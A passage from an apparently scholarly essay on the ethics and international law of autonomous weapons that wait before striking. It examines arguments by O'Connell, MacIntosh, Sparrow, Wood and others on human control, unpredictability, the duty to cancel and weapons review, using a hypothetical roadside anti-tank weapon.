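A tank crew driving down a road to surrender would set off the old PARM. They would probably set off its imagined successor too, unless a soldier was watching. Mary Ellen O'Connell, who teaches international law at the University of Notre Dame, argues in *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014) that better sensors cannot make up for the absence of a person. She wants a treaty that requires a human decision to kill "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

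### Conscience and the last chance to stop

Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law allows killing only as an exception, when it is necessary, and what is necessary depends on the circumstances.
2. Even when the law allows it, the decision to kill is a moral judgement and takes a conscience.
3. A machine has no conscience, and nobody can hold it accountable, because the law on killing looks for a guilty state of mind.
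4. A person who programmed the machine months or years earlier does not fill the gap, because she no longer has any meaningful involvement in the killing.
5. So a person must decide at the moment of killing, or very close to it.

These objections do not depend on machines making mistakes. O'Connell thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. But even if scientists built a computer with something like a conscience, she would not let it decide whether to kill, because it could not be held accountable for the result.

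The fourth step of O'Connell's argument matters most for a weapon that waits. In it, she responds to two lawyers, Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who argue that people always remain part of the decision because they build and program the weapon. She replies that the present system of accountability developed around people who were close to the killing, and that Schmitt and Thurnher offer no evidence that it would work when people's involvement ends months before the killing.

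Accountability seems to be the weaker argument for a time limit. Someone who posts a letter bomb is no less responsible for the death because the post is slow. (Whether the engineer in the valley is legally liable for a strike she did not foresee is a separate question.) Conscience is the better argument, but O'Connell still needs to explain why a person must exercise it when the weapon strikes rather than when it is deployed.

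Her opponent Duncan MacIntosh, in *Fire and Forget* (2021), sums up her position by calling the moment before death "the last reconsideration moment". He compares it to the final phone call to a governor who may still stop an execution. The call matters because new evidence may have turned up since the trial, or the governor may see the old evidence differently, and neither can help the prisoner after the execution.

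In a later article, *Banning Autonomous Weapons* (2023), O'Connell writes that respect for human dignity requires a person to be present when the decision to take a life is made. Taken literally, this condition is met by the engineer, who was present when she activated the weapon and, on the projectile model, thereby decided to kill. O'Connell plainly does not mean this. She compares autonomous weapons to robots that slaughter cattle, where nobody's conscience is engaged in the killing once someone has decided that the herd will die. She therefore does not count a decision to kill the herd as a decision to kill each animal. Her argument assumes something close to the mine model, on which the decision about each victim is still open when the victim arrives. Someone who accepts the projectile model will think that the engineer already made that decision when she activated the weapon.

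### MacIntosh's reasons for deciding early

MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, thinks human control is the wrong thing to demand. He argues that we would choose a good robot that would not kill an undeserving person over a bad human who would. He cares instead about "meaningful moral control", which means that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about.

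He imagines a user with decent aims who follows the law of war and tries to maximise moral expected utility. For each action, she multiplies the moral value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. He argues that such a user would often do better to decide once and not reconsider, and he lists thirteen kinds of situation where this is so.

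In one case, which resembles a firing squad, several operators each launch a drone at the same target. If they can all watch the drones' progress and recall their own, each may pull back if he learns that his drone will probably be the one that kills. Then nobody kills the target, or the last operator does and bears the guilt alone. In the other case, an attacker has to stop a roomful of people to save many more. He can throw in a grenade, or he can move around the room at superhuman speed, choosing which piece of shrapnel goes into which body. The injuries are the same, but MacIntosh thinks the second method is worse because it requires so many deliberate choices about whom to kill and whom to maim.

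The table groups his cases, and the last column shows how they apply to a weapon that waits thirty days. He does not apply them to such a weapon case by case.

| Reason to decide early | MacIntosh's example | Over thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement is clearest at activation | A planner who expects confusion or temptation later | Weakens as her information ages |
| Long-term good outweighs immediate horror | Not calling back the planes bound for Hiroshima and Nagasaki, if the bombing would save more lives than it cost | Holds while the good is still achievable |
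| A threat works only if nobody can relent | A doomsday machine that retaliates automatically | Holds while there is someone to deter |
| Nobody can stop the weapon | A bullet as it reaches the skin | A poor guide, since a bullet lands almost at once |
| A recall link would let the enemy in | A hacked radio link | Holds |
| It spares the people who would decide | Trauma; the drone operators | Holds if the strike is still justified |
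| Less deliberate killing is less bad | The grenade | Holds if everyone in reach is still a proper target |
| The machine is more precise | Guns that defend an aircraft carrier, with only enemies overhead | Holds while only enemies are there |
| The machine is faster | A weapon that would have to pause for approval | Matters in the last seconds, not during the wait |
| The machine is learning | A robot that improves its moral decisions in battle | Irrelevant to a weapon with fixed software |
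| Nobody is available | A remote power installation with too few guards | Made for a long wait |

MacIntosh accepts that many of these reasons hold only while the facts stay the same. If the user learns that far more people will die than she predicted, she should reconsider and perhaps abort. But if she only feels the compassion she expected to feel, she should carry on, because she took that into account at the start.

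The philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes an intermediate case, in which a person about to kill realizes that any death is more horrible than she had thought. MacIntosh replies that in many killings, the killer is unlikely to learn anything of this kind. The killer can also learn afterwards, by visiting the scene or talking to witnesses and relatives. This helps with her next decision, but it comes too late for the person already killed.

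He also says that when a weapon takes a long time to arrive, a user who discovers a mistake and cannot recall the weapon may have a duty to warn the target, if a message can get there first. On this view, a long wait creates duties, so the engineer might have to broadcast a warning to the farmers when she hears that they are going home, even though she cannot switch anything off.

### How much a difference of degree matters

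MacIntosh concludes that, once a user has reasonably judged that nobody should reconsider, the difference between a weapon that strikes within seconds and one that strikes years later is "merely one of degree". This is true, but the degree matters a great deal by his own measure.

Let *p* be the chance that a later review would wrongly stop a justified strike, for instance because the operator loses her nerve, and *G* the good that the strike would have done. Let *q* be the chance that the review would rightly stop an unjustified strike, and *B* the harm that stopping it would prevent. A binding decision is better than a revisable one when *pG* is greater than *qB*.

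Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day there is a 2% chance of a truce, a return of civilians or some other change that should stop the weapon. Over five seconds, the chance of such a change is about one in a million, so even a slight risk that the operator will lose her nerve could justify a binding decision. Over thirty days, it is about 45%. The value of *q* is lower, because it counts only cases where someone notices the change and the weapon would otherwise have struck. But *q* rises steeply with the wait, while an operator is about as likely to lose her nerve after nineteen days as after five seconds. Hacking is the main drawback of revisability that does grow with the wait, because a link left open for a month gives the enemy longer to break in.

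MacIntosh takes a similar view of landmines. He thinks the mistake is to lay them with no plan for deactivating them, even though armies can predict that they will need to do so when the fighting stops, if not sooner. He would accept mines that decay into something harmless, or that armies can switch off and collect. Until the mines decay or are switched off, he sees nothing wrong with leaving them unsupervised, especially if they are designed to harm only the enemy or are placed where almost certainly nobody else would go.

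The engineer's thirty-day timer is a kind of deactivation plan. But a harvest is at least as predictable as a ceasefire, and she chose a period that included the harvest. By MacIntosh's standard, she probably should not have left the weapon there for so long. He can conclude this without requiring anyone to be watching on the nineteenth day.

### Respect between the killer and the killed

In *Robots and respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) is more concerned with the person who dies. He builds on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to another person must be aimed at him "as a subject" and express an attitude to him, not just to the situation. On this view, even enemies stand in a relation of respect. An attempt to kill can meet Nagel's requirement if the attacker acknowledges what makes the other person a legitimate target and accepts that a civilian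 would have had a right not to be attacked.

Sparrow argues that this relation is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack, because in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die. But he recognizes that this treats the robot as the killer, which is odd unless the robot is a moral agent. We could just as well say that the officer kills and the robot is only the means. The relation would then hold between the officer and the people who die, and the argument would be much weaker.

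An officer who uses an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom she will kill, but Sparrow doubts that this rules out respect. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away probably doesn't know who is there either. With mines and improvised bombs, it isn't even settled yet who the victim will be. If respect is possible with these weapons, Sparrow sees no clear reason why it should be impossible with autonomous ones.

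Whether a weapon's victims are merely unknown to the attacker or not yet settled depends partly on time. A subsonic cruise missile takes more than an hour to fly 1,000 km, and people can enter or leave the target building during the flight. A longer flight makes the missile more like a mine, whose victims are not settled when it is laid.

Sparrow is not wholly comfortable with calling the robot just a tool. The more advocates praise the robot's ability to make complex decisions, the harder he finds it to believe that it merely passes on its user's intention. This doubt does not apply to a simple mine, which makes no complex decisions.

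Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. Societies differ on what counts as mistreating a corpse, he argues, but mutilating an enemy's corpse is still wrong because it expresses disrespect. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots being allowed to kill people, and takes it to show that most people think being killed by a robot is treatment fit for vermin. He admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

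Sparrow's appeal to convention probably does not show that using the roadside weapon is disrespectful. People who recoil from a robot that hunts human beings may not feel that using an anti-tank mine insults a tank's crew. Conventions also change. If armies used autonomous weapons for a generation and the public got used to them, Sparrow would have to find another argument or accept that using them was no longer disrespectful.

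### Mines, shells and cruise missiles

A rule that a person must decide at the moment of killing would affect many weapons that armies already have. O'Connell, who traces target-triggered weapons back to camouflaged pits and spring guns, accepts many of these consequences. She hopes that her rule would reinforce the ban on landmines and lead even states outside the mine treaty to consider themselves bound. It might also force states to refit intercontinental ballistic missiles so that someone could abort them, since they strike many minutes after launch. A cruise missile that flies for an hour would also need a way to stop it. An ordinary artillery shell would comply because it lands so soon after the gunner fires.

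O'Connell would be more lenient with defensive weapons, such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as long as they operate on the state's own territory or on the high seas. An army that mines its own border would presumably claim this exception too, so it might cover some of the weapons that wait longest before they strike.

Someone who thinks missiles are acceptable can reply that if the argument would also rule out many ordinary weapons, one of its premises may be wrong. Sparrow acknowledges that it might seem unfair to reject autonomous weapons for features they share with weapons that the ethics of war has not rejected. But a weapon may still be wrong even if it is accepted. As Sparrow also points out, people once considered chemical weapons a legitimate means of war.

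The opposite reply, which is more or less O'Connell's position, is that mines were wrong all along. Many people are already uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, and Sparrow suggests the comparison may make them think worse of the familiar weapons rather than better of the new ones.

The lack of a human decision at the moment of killing is not the best explanation of what was wrong with mines. Sauer observes that states accept anti-tank mines that switch themselves off after a time, and nobody decides at the moment those fire. MacIntosh's explanation, that armies laid mines with no plan for deactivating them, better accounts for why states object to some mines and not others. So does the fact that a tripwire cannot distinguish a soldier from a child. A conventional cruise missile has neither fault. States' acceptance of anti-tank mines is only modest evidence, since they may tolerate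 these mines simply because they find them useful.

Nagel's principle can also be an objection to mines without being an objection to autonomous weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins suggest in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that Sparrow misapplies the principle. On their reading, an attack respects its victim if it targets him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and not for his ethnic group or his presence in a certain area. An anti-personnel mine kills people for being in a certain area. The roadside weapon attacks people for driving a tank when it works as the engineer hopes, so it would show disrespect mainly to the farmer.

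### Rights that soldiers give up only to one another

Skerker and colleagues look for an objection that applies to autonomous weapons but not to guns and missiles. They begin with why soldiers may kill each other. People ordinarily have a right not to be killed by others. Someone who enlists takes on a role in which he in effect cedes this right to enemy combatants who fight by the rules, and they cede theirs to him.

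An enemy soldier can cede his right not to be killed only to someone capable of bearing duties, which requires understanding moral rules and the value of a human life. The three philosophers think that a machine cannot have this understanding, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die. An officer also cannot pass her permission to kill on to the machine, just as an accountant who may see a client's finances may not send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An officer who sends a robot to kill therefore wrongs the enemy soldier, even if he is a legitimate target by every other test.

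A gun differs from an autonomous weapon because the soldier does the targeting. So does a long-range missile, since the officer on the submarine makes the decision and can grasp its gravity, however far away the target is. The person deciding must meet a certain standard, though O'Connell holds that even a severely impaired person's decision to kill respects the victim more than a machine's does. Skerker and colleagues put an army of sadistic sociopaths in the same class as an army of trained dogs, because soldiers cede no rights to either.

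A referee posed a dilemma to them. If the weapon is too simple to follow the rules of war, it is a tool and the officer does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow them, it must be a moral agent, and soldiers could cede their rights to it. They accept the first half but reply to the second that a machine that doesn't understand the rules could still obey them better than soldiers do. It might react faster and mistake cameras for guns less often, yet have no capacity for moral judgement.

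Their concession keeps the argument from ruling out too much, but it also exempts the simplest mines, including those that can wait for years. It also creates a puzzling threshold. Designers might improve the old PARM one sensor at a time, so that it spared more and more civilian trucks. At some point the officer would stop using a tool and start delegating a killing, and she would then wrong tank crews whom she could have killed with the cruder version without wronging them. Skerker and colleagues do not say where this point is, and Wood would deny that it exists, since he thinks weapons only ever carry out their users' processes.

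They want to explain why so many people find robot killing repugnant, not to make a general case against these weapons. One of the three admits that he does not find it more repugnant than killing by terrorists. Their explanation also assumes that soldiers on both sides of a war have an equal right to kill, which philosophers disagree about.

### Reasons that lapse during the wait

The objections raised by Sparrow and by Skerker and colleagues would apply even to a sophisticated weapon that killed one second after activation. A long wait adds a different problem because the reasons for killing may no longer apply when the weapon strikes.

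They can lapse for a single person or for a whole region. Sparrow doubts that any machine without human-level intelligence could distinguish an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush, or a working warship from one whose crew is struggling to keep it afloat. He is more hopeful about confined zones where nearly everything is a military target, including, more controversially, places that civilians have had enough warning to leave. But such a zone may not last, as happened in the valley when the farmers came back.

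A truce raises a problem even for the simple weapons that Skerker and colleagues exempt. On their account, soldiers cede their rights to enemies who are fighting under the norms of war. If the war ends on the tenth day, soldiers presumably stop ceding those rights. A tank crew killed on the nineteenth day has then ceded nothing that would permit the killing, whether the weapon was a robot or a pressure mine.

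This gives O'Connell only part of what she wants. To deal with a truce or a harvest, someone has to learn of the change and be able to stop the weapon, and that person could do so days before any vehicle arrives. MacIntosh would let a machine stop it if the machine could detect the change. A human decision at the moment of killing helps when the reason to strike disappears in the last minute, such as when a crew waves a white flag from the turret, but only if the person deciding can see the flag. The Ukrainian pilots who ambush vehicles with waiting drones can see it through the camera.

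In *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, an earlier version of the paper, MacIntosh (2014) writes that deploying a robot is ethically not much different from deploying a soldier, since in both cases a commander relies on an agent she does not directly control. Armies do work this way. A commander who orders a platoon to hold a road for thirty days and destroy any tanks cannot say whom it will kill, or when. But she can give the order in advance because the soldiers will decide whether to fire when a target appears. Their sergeant will hear about a truce and will not mistake a harvester for a tank.

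## Whether an unpredictable strike is an unlawful one

A sergeant who guards a road for thirty days can look at each vehicle before his platoon fires. The same rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind the engineer in the valley, but she had to do all her checking before she left. Some writers conclude that people cannot obey those rules if they use a weapon whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

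### The argument from unpredictability

Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who study the ethics of technology, make this case in *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022). According to Wood, they argue that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable and so cannot count as discriminate weapons. The "due care" of the title connects the two claims. Spelled out, the argument is roughly:

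1. Autonomous weapons are unpredictable by nature.
2. The principle of distinction requires a user to take due care that her attack falls on military targets.
3. She cannot take that care with a weapon whose behaviour she cannot foresee.
4. Attacks with autonomous weapons are therefore indiscriminate.

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I could provide a legal basis for this conclusion. It prohibits the use of weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires, as well as weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

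The third step is convincing if the user knows neither what kinds of things her weapon will strike nor how often it errs, because she then has nothing to base her precautions on. It is much weaker if she only doesn't know which particular target the weapon will hit. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know which soldiers he will hit either, and nobody calls his attack indiscriminate for that reason. So the argument works only if users can't predict even what kinds of things autonomous weapons will strike.

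In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the ICRC says that every autonomous weapon involves some uncertainty about when, where or why it will attack, but it uses the term "inherent unpredictability" only when AI and machine learning control the targeting. In 2021 it recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, which implies that some are predictable.

### Whether the definition requires learning

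Wood replies that Blanchard and Taddeo define autonomous weapons much more narrowly than most people do. He says their definition requires learning or some other capacity that will eventually make the weapon unpredictable to its users. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, add that such a definition settles the legal question before any discussion, because if every autonomous weapon rewrites its own program in the field, the only reasonable conclusion is a complete ban.

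Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) write in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* that both rule-based and learning systems can be autonomous. Their definition requires at a minimum that the weapon can change its own "internal states" in pursuit of a goal, without another agent's direct intervention. The weapon "may also" be able to change its "transition rules", the rules by which it passes from one state to another. Only this second ability amounts to learning. A weapon that switches itself from listening to tracking when it detects a heavy engine has changed its state. If it also used last week's traffic to revise how it identifies a heavy engine, it would have changed its rules.

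Wood is therefore wrong that the definition requires learning, but leaving it optional weakens Taddeo and Blanchard's argument. They trace unpredictability to adaptability, which their definition makes optional, so the claim that autonomous weapons are inherently unpredictable cannot be true of every weapon they define. If they required learning, the argument would cover hardly any weapon now in service.

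Lundgren and Wood also go too far when they write that it would be illegal to deploy any system that can change its own internal states. A naval gun's computer changes its internal state whenever it starts to track a missile, and Wood accepts such guns as lawful. Taddeo and Blanchard are partly responsible for the confusion, because they give the weights of a neural network as an example of an internal state, and a network that changes its weights is learning.

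The two sides nearly agree about weapons that do keep learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the tests the law requires, and that its unpredictability would breach Article 51. This may be too broad. Suppose a sea mine like CAPTOR adjusted itself to the background noise of the deep ocean, within limits its designers had fixed. It would have almost nothing civilian to hit, however much its sensitivity changed.

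The argument also seems not to cover the roadside weapon. Taddeo and Blanchard exclude landmines, which they call automatic because a specific trigger causes the explosion and the mine pursues no goal. The engineer's weapon fires whenever noise and vibration match a tank's, so it is probably automatic too. Blanchard and Taddeo worry about weapons whose rules may change. The engineer's weapon keeps the same rules for thirty days, but she still cannot say what it will hit because the traffic changes.

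Most official definitions don't address this source of uncertainty. Of the twelve that Taddeo and Blanchard collected from states and organisations, only Norway's mentions time limits. It excludes highly automatic weapons already in use that operate within tight limits of space and time. China's 2018 definition lists "indiscriminate effect" as a basic characteristic of lethal autonomous weapons, so any weapon that meets the definition would be unlawful.

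### Predictable enough for a mission

Wood's main argument, which does not depend on definitions, is that lawfulness usually depends on the attack rather than the device. Rifles and grenades cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the law doesn't require them to. On this view, a commander should ask whether a weapon is "predictable enough" for a particular mission, and a less predictable weapon is fit for fewer missions.

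To answer, she has to know what the weapon does reliably, what it does badly, and in which situations its behavior would lead it to civilians. When a weapon may hit civilians by mistake, Wood asks whether she expects them to be there, whether she expects the weapon to strike them, whether another weapon would reduce the harm, and whether the harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

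A predictable weapon can fail this test. If the roadside weapon classified every harvester as a tank, its behaviour would be predictable. An engineer might lawfully leave it beside a farm road for a week in January, but not during the harvest.

The kind of war also affects how hard it is to identify a lawful target. Wood thinks that when regular armies fight each other, recognising a tank or a bunker is fairly simple. In civil wars, fighters and civilians may dress alike, drive the same vehicles and carry the same guns, so attackers often have to hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting, which a roadside microphone cannot detect. Even between regular armies, the problem can arise. Wood notes that both sides in Ukraine have used civilian vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount assaults. A weapon set to attack tanks would ignore these vehicles, but setting it to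 attack vans would also put civilian drivers at risk.

Wood's standard is better than a single verdict on all autonomous weapons because it allows for the difference between CAPTOR's empty surroundings and the valley's crowded ones. But the word "enough" leaves a great deal to the commander's judgment. With the invented traffic figures for the roadside weapon, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle was about 4%, and the standard doesn't settle whether that is low enough. The standard also has to apply to the full length of the mission, since a traffic forecast that is good enough for two days may be worthless for thirty.

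### The command centre by numbers

Wood calls his example of the bomb, the drone and the command centre "Urban HQ". He stipulates that the centre is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, and stresses that the figure is only illustrative. A few dozen people work in an office next door during the day.

| | Bomb | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths in the centre | 5–10, everyone there | 3–5, by mistaken identity |
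| Danger to the office next door | Small | None, if it stays in the centre |
| Within the limit of twenty? | Yes | Yes |

Both weapons satisfy proportionality. But attackers must also choose means that minimise civilian harm, so Wood concludes that dropping the bomb would be illegal when the drone is available. He allows an exception if the attacker needs the drone intact for a later mission. According to Wood, some scholars and the International Criminal Court would say that the bomb breaches distinction anyway, because the attacker knows the bomb cannot destroy the centre without killing the civilians. He rejects this view because it would reward armies for hiding behind hostages.

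The drone in this example is very inaccurate. Taking the middle of each range, it kills about four of the seven or eight civilians it encounters. It is still the lawful choice because the building limits how many civilians it can encounter.

Suppose the attacker lets Wood's drone search the office as well, during working hours. The drone mistakes telephone receivers for pistols, so it could attack workers who are using the telephone. If it kills half of three dozen workers, those eighteen deaths and the four in the command centre total twenty-two, which exceeds the limit. The drone's software is unchanged, and the attack may have lasted only a few minutes longer.

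Time can have the same effect as space. If the drone stays in the command centre for a month, new cleaners, visitors and repairmen will come into the building. The limit of twenty deaths will change too, because it depends on the value of the commanders inside. If they move out on the third day, destroying their old headquarters may bring no advantage, in which case no civilian deaths are acceptable. So during a wait, the expected harm can rise while the amount of harm the attack could justify falls.

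Comparison with a bomb also makes Wood's drone look better. The engineer in the valley had gentler alternatives, such as a three-day timer, a radio link, or a team with an anti-tank missile watching the road. She may have had good reasons to reject the team, since its members would be in danger and the law demands only feasible precautions. But choosing the more selective of two weapons doesn't justify letting it wait longer than necessary. Wood's concession that weapons without limits of time and place could endanger large areas supports this. By his own standard, a commander who extends the wait may make a weapon too unpredictable to use lawfully.

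### When the attack happens

Most of these duties concern attacks. For an artillery shell, it hardly matters whether the attack happens when the gunner fires or when the shell lands. For a weapon that waits, the attack could happen when somebody places it, when somebody activates it, or when it strikes.

Wood argues that an attacker who sends the drone into the command centre has directed it at a military objective, whatever it then does inside. On this reading, the attack is the whole operation against the building, and each shot is part of it. Wood cites Jonathan Kwik, a specialist in international law, as making similar points. Kwik examines the question in *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024). The Dutch government's 2017 definition, which Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, also connects the attack with the decision to deploy, describing an autonomous weapon as one that people deploy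 "on the understanding that an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention".

The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol supports a different answer. It records a general feeling that laying a mine becomes an attack when the mine directly endangers someone. That could happen as soon as the mine is activated on a busy road, or much later on an empty one.

| The attack happens at | Verifying the target | Weighing the harm | Cancelling |
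|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Finished before anyone switches the weapon on | One estimate, on the oldest information | Possible from placement onwards |
| Activation, and continues until strike or expiry | Covers a type of target and an area | One estimate for the whole wait, unless users revise it | Required throughout the wait, if the facts change |
| Strike | Concerns one vehicle, with nobody there to check it | A separate estimate for each strike | Limited to the last moments |

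Placement is the least plausible moment to treat as the attack. Soldiers could put out Sauer's imagined successor to the PARM and leave it switched off for weeks. Until they switch it on, it is no more an attack than a shell in a warehouse. Soldiers place and arm the old PARM on the same visit, so the difference between placing and arming hardly matters for that weapon.

If the attack happens only at the strike, the user has to think about the vehicle that the weapon hits. But somebody must verify that vehicle, and in the valley nobody could. O'Connell responds by requiring a person at the moment of the strike. Another response, close to the ICRC's position, is to let people perform the duties beforehand for every strike that might occur. Treating the strike as the attack also seems to leave no attack to cancel during the wait. The engineer's commanders would still have to take constant care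 to spare civilians during that time, because this obligation applies to military operations in general.

The activation answer has the opposite fault, because it lets a user hide the worst days in an average for the whole deployment. Take the same invented traffic figures, but suppose the tanks leave for good after ten days and forty civilian vehicles then pass each day. The chance that the weapon hits a civilian vehicle during the month is just under 5%, barely more than if the tanks had stayed, because the weapon will almost certainly have fired before the tenth day. But if it is still waiting on the eleventh day, it can hit only civilians. A commander who made one estimate for the month could call the deployment proportionate even though it included twenty days with no possible military benefit.

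The most sensible reading is probably that the attack starts at activation and continues until the weapon strikes or expires, or its users switch it off. This reading gives the duty to cancel a clear role during the wait, because people can cancel only something that is under way. To avoid the averaging problem, users should judge each part of the wait separately when they set the timer. If the engineer can foresee that the tenth to thirtieth days may bring farmers and no tanks, she has no reason to keep the weapon active on those days.

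Wood's view that only people act, and that weapons merely execute processes, implies that the engineer carried out the attack. It does not establish whether her act ended when she activated the weapon, as posting a letter ends when it drops into the postbox, or lasted as long as she could still influence the result.

### The duty to cancel

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. In the valley, the farmers' return made both problems likely, but their return was not apparent to the engineer.

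It might have become apparent to someone else in her army, such as a reconnaissance pilot who photographed harvesters in the fields on the twelfth day. His headquarters could not have switched the weapon off, but could have sent a patrol to disarm it, destroyed it with artillery, or warned the farmers. Another part of Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. An army that has hidden a weapon beside a road will often claim that circumstances do not permit a warning. That claim is weaker once the tanks have left the valley, because there is no enemy there to surprise.

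A surrender could create the same problem. Wood points out that soldiers who want protection must clearly express their intention to surrender, and that crews can do so over open radio channels. If a tank battalion surrenders by radio on the eighteenth day, the engineer's army knows it may no longer attack those crews. Since the army cannot reach the weapon in time, it should at least warn them to stay off the road.

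The text of Article 57 imposes a duty to cancel but doesn't expressly require a recall link. Nobody can cancel a shell in flight either, though a shell leaves far less time than a waiting weapon for new facts to emerge. The duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm is a better legal argument for a link. If a version with a link was available and would have worked, the commander needs a reason for sending the engineer out without it. Jamming, cost or the danger of revealing the weapon's position may be good reasons in some places.

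Devitt reports that the ICRC goes further, calling for effective human supervision and for timely intervention and deactivation. Under that policy, the engineer's weapon would be unacceptable even if no better version existed. The policy would add a clear rule, whereas under Article 57 armies can argue about what was feasible.

### What the user could have known

Lawyers generally judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known, not by how things turned out. Wood cites the "Rendulic rule", which comes from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, lawyers assess a person on the information reasonably available when he planned, authorised or executed an action. Different people in the same battle may therefore face different standards, because a soldier clearing a trench can see that an enemy is badly wounded, while a pilot strafing that trench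 cannot.

Under this rule, the strike on the harvester was not unlawful merely because it killed a farmer. The engineer knew on the first day that scouts expected tanks and that the farmers had left. If that was all she could reasonably have found out, her attack may have been lawful. She could not have known then what would happen on the nineteenth day, but the harvest was predictable, and she could have asked when it was due.

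The rule could also reward ignorance if lawyers applied it carelessly. An army that bought cheaper weapons without cameras or radio links would learn nothing about farmers on the road, and would have fewer decisions to answer for than an army that had this equipment and had to act on what it learned. The duty to do everything feasible to verify targets helps to prevent this, since it requires people to look for information as well as to use what they have. To have much effect on a weapon that waits, the duty must also influence which weapon they choose, because the engineer can feasibly do very little once she has walked away from a weapon without a link.

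A link can also create a new decision. If headquarters hears about the harvest on the twelfth day and could switch the weapon off, leaving it on is a choice people make with what they know that day. They can no longer rely on the scouts' original report.

### Unlawful by nature or unlawful in a given use

Some writers argue that the weapons themselves are unlawful, not only particular deployments. O'Connell calls fully autonomous weapons "inherently unlawful", which would make every use of them illegal, even in an empty desert. Wood mostly rejects such claims, but he accepts that Article 51 prohibits weapons that cannot be used discriminately, so his principle that the law is about attacks rather than devices has exceptions.

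Lawyers' usual examples of weapons that are unlawful by nature are the German V-2 rocket, which could hit a city but not a chosen factory in it, and germs that spread beyond the soldiers they first infect. These differ from weapons that are dangerous only in the wrong place. To show that an autonomous weapon is unlawful by nature, a critic has to show that in no realistic use could its user both direct it at military objectives and limit its effects.

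The roadside weapon does not meet this description. An engineer could use it for two days on a road that only tanks can reach. CAPTOR could be used throughout an entire environment where it hardly endangered civilians. On these facts, both weapons can be used lawfully. Whether it is lawful to leave the roadside weapon in the valley for thirty days is a separate question.

A weapon with no timer and no recall is a harder case. Its user can choose where it stands but cannot limit how long it stays dangerous, so it more plausibly counts as a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. A defender might still put it inside a fenced base and promise to collect it later. How realistic that use is depends on whether armies keep such promises after a retreat or a defeat. Treaties on mines add some specific limits to the general principles.

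Wood also notes that a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier would be impermissible, because Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors. He suggests that autonomous weapons should either recognise soldiers who are out of the fight or avoid the problem in another way, for instance by striking only once. The roadside weapon passes this test because it has a single shot, but a swarm that kept returning to the same wrecked column might not.

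### What a legal review can establish

Before an army uses a new weapon, its state has to check whether the weapon is legal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists this duty separately from commanders' duty to take care in each attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using the weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

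The phrase "in some or all circumstances" covers both kinds of illegality. Reviewers should reject a weapon if every use of it would be unlawful. If only some uses would be unlawful, they can approve it for the others and tell commanders which uses to avoid. Wood's *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024) adds that states must test new weapons adequately to ensure they comply with the laws of war.

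The ICRC holds that reviewers must fully understand a weapon's capabilities and foresee its effects, mainly through testing. A weapon that keeps learning after approval undermines this because its behaviour can change after it is tested, and UNIDIR reports that some people doubt whether adaptive systems can satisfy Article 36 at all. Software updates between deployments raise a similar concern, but the army can test them before using the weapon again.

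The roadside weapon raises a different difficulty. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* (2025) argues that states negotiated the law of war on the assumption that commanders understand how their weapons work and can predict the results. When a conventional weapon goes wrong, the paper assumes the likely cause is a user's mistake, an earlier mistake in design or procurement, or physical damage. The roadside weapon may have been undamaged and free of design faults when it hit the harvester. Any mistake the engineer made was about the valley, and a reviewer in the capital could not have tested for it.

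A reviewer can still establish a good deal:

- what sets the weapon off, including farm machinery and recordings of tanks;
- how often each type of vehicle sets it off;
- how reliably the timer disarms it in cold, heat and mud;
- whether a recall signal works at the distances and under the jamming that the army expects.

Error rates for separate types of vehicle are more useful than a single average because they still hold when the mix of traffic changes. In the earlier example, cars never triggered the weapon and harvesters triggered it once in fifty passes. Five hundred test passes by harvesters would produce about ten shots, enough to estimate the rate at between roughly 1% and 4%. A commander could then apply the rate to her own road. If ten harvesters and no tanks used it each day, the weapon would have about a 45% chance of hitting a harvester within three days. A timer setting that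 seems cautious for most of the year would be far too long in that week.

The reviewer cannot know how many harvesters will use a particular road, or whether the two armies will sign a truce, but he can make approval depend on somebody finding out. For example, he could approve the weapon for up to three days where scouts have counted the traffic within the past week, require a new decision before anyone extends the wait, and forbid its use on farm roads at harvest time. If an engineer ignores those conditions, the review remains valid for the weapon but does not support her decision to leave it there.

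## Who is liable for a strike nobody foresaw

Criminal liability for the strike on the harvester would depend mostly on what the people behind it foresaw. Investigators would learn from the review file what the engineer's army knew about the weapon, but they would also need to find out what she knew about the valley. Her state may have to pay compensation even if nobody foresaw the strike.

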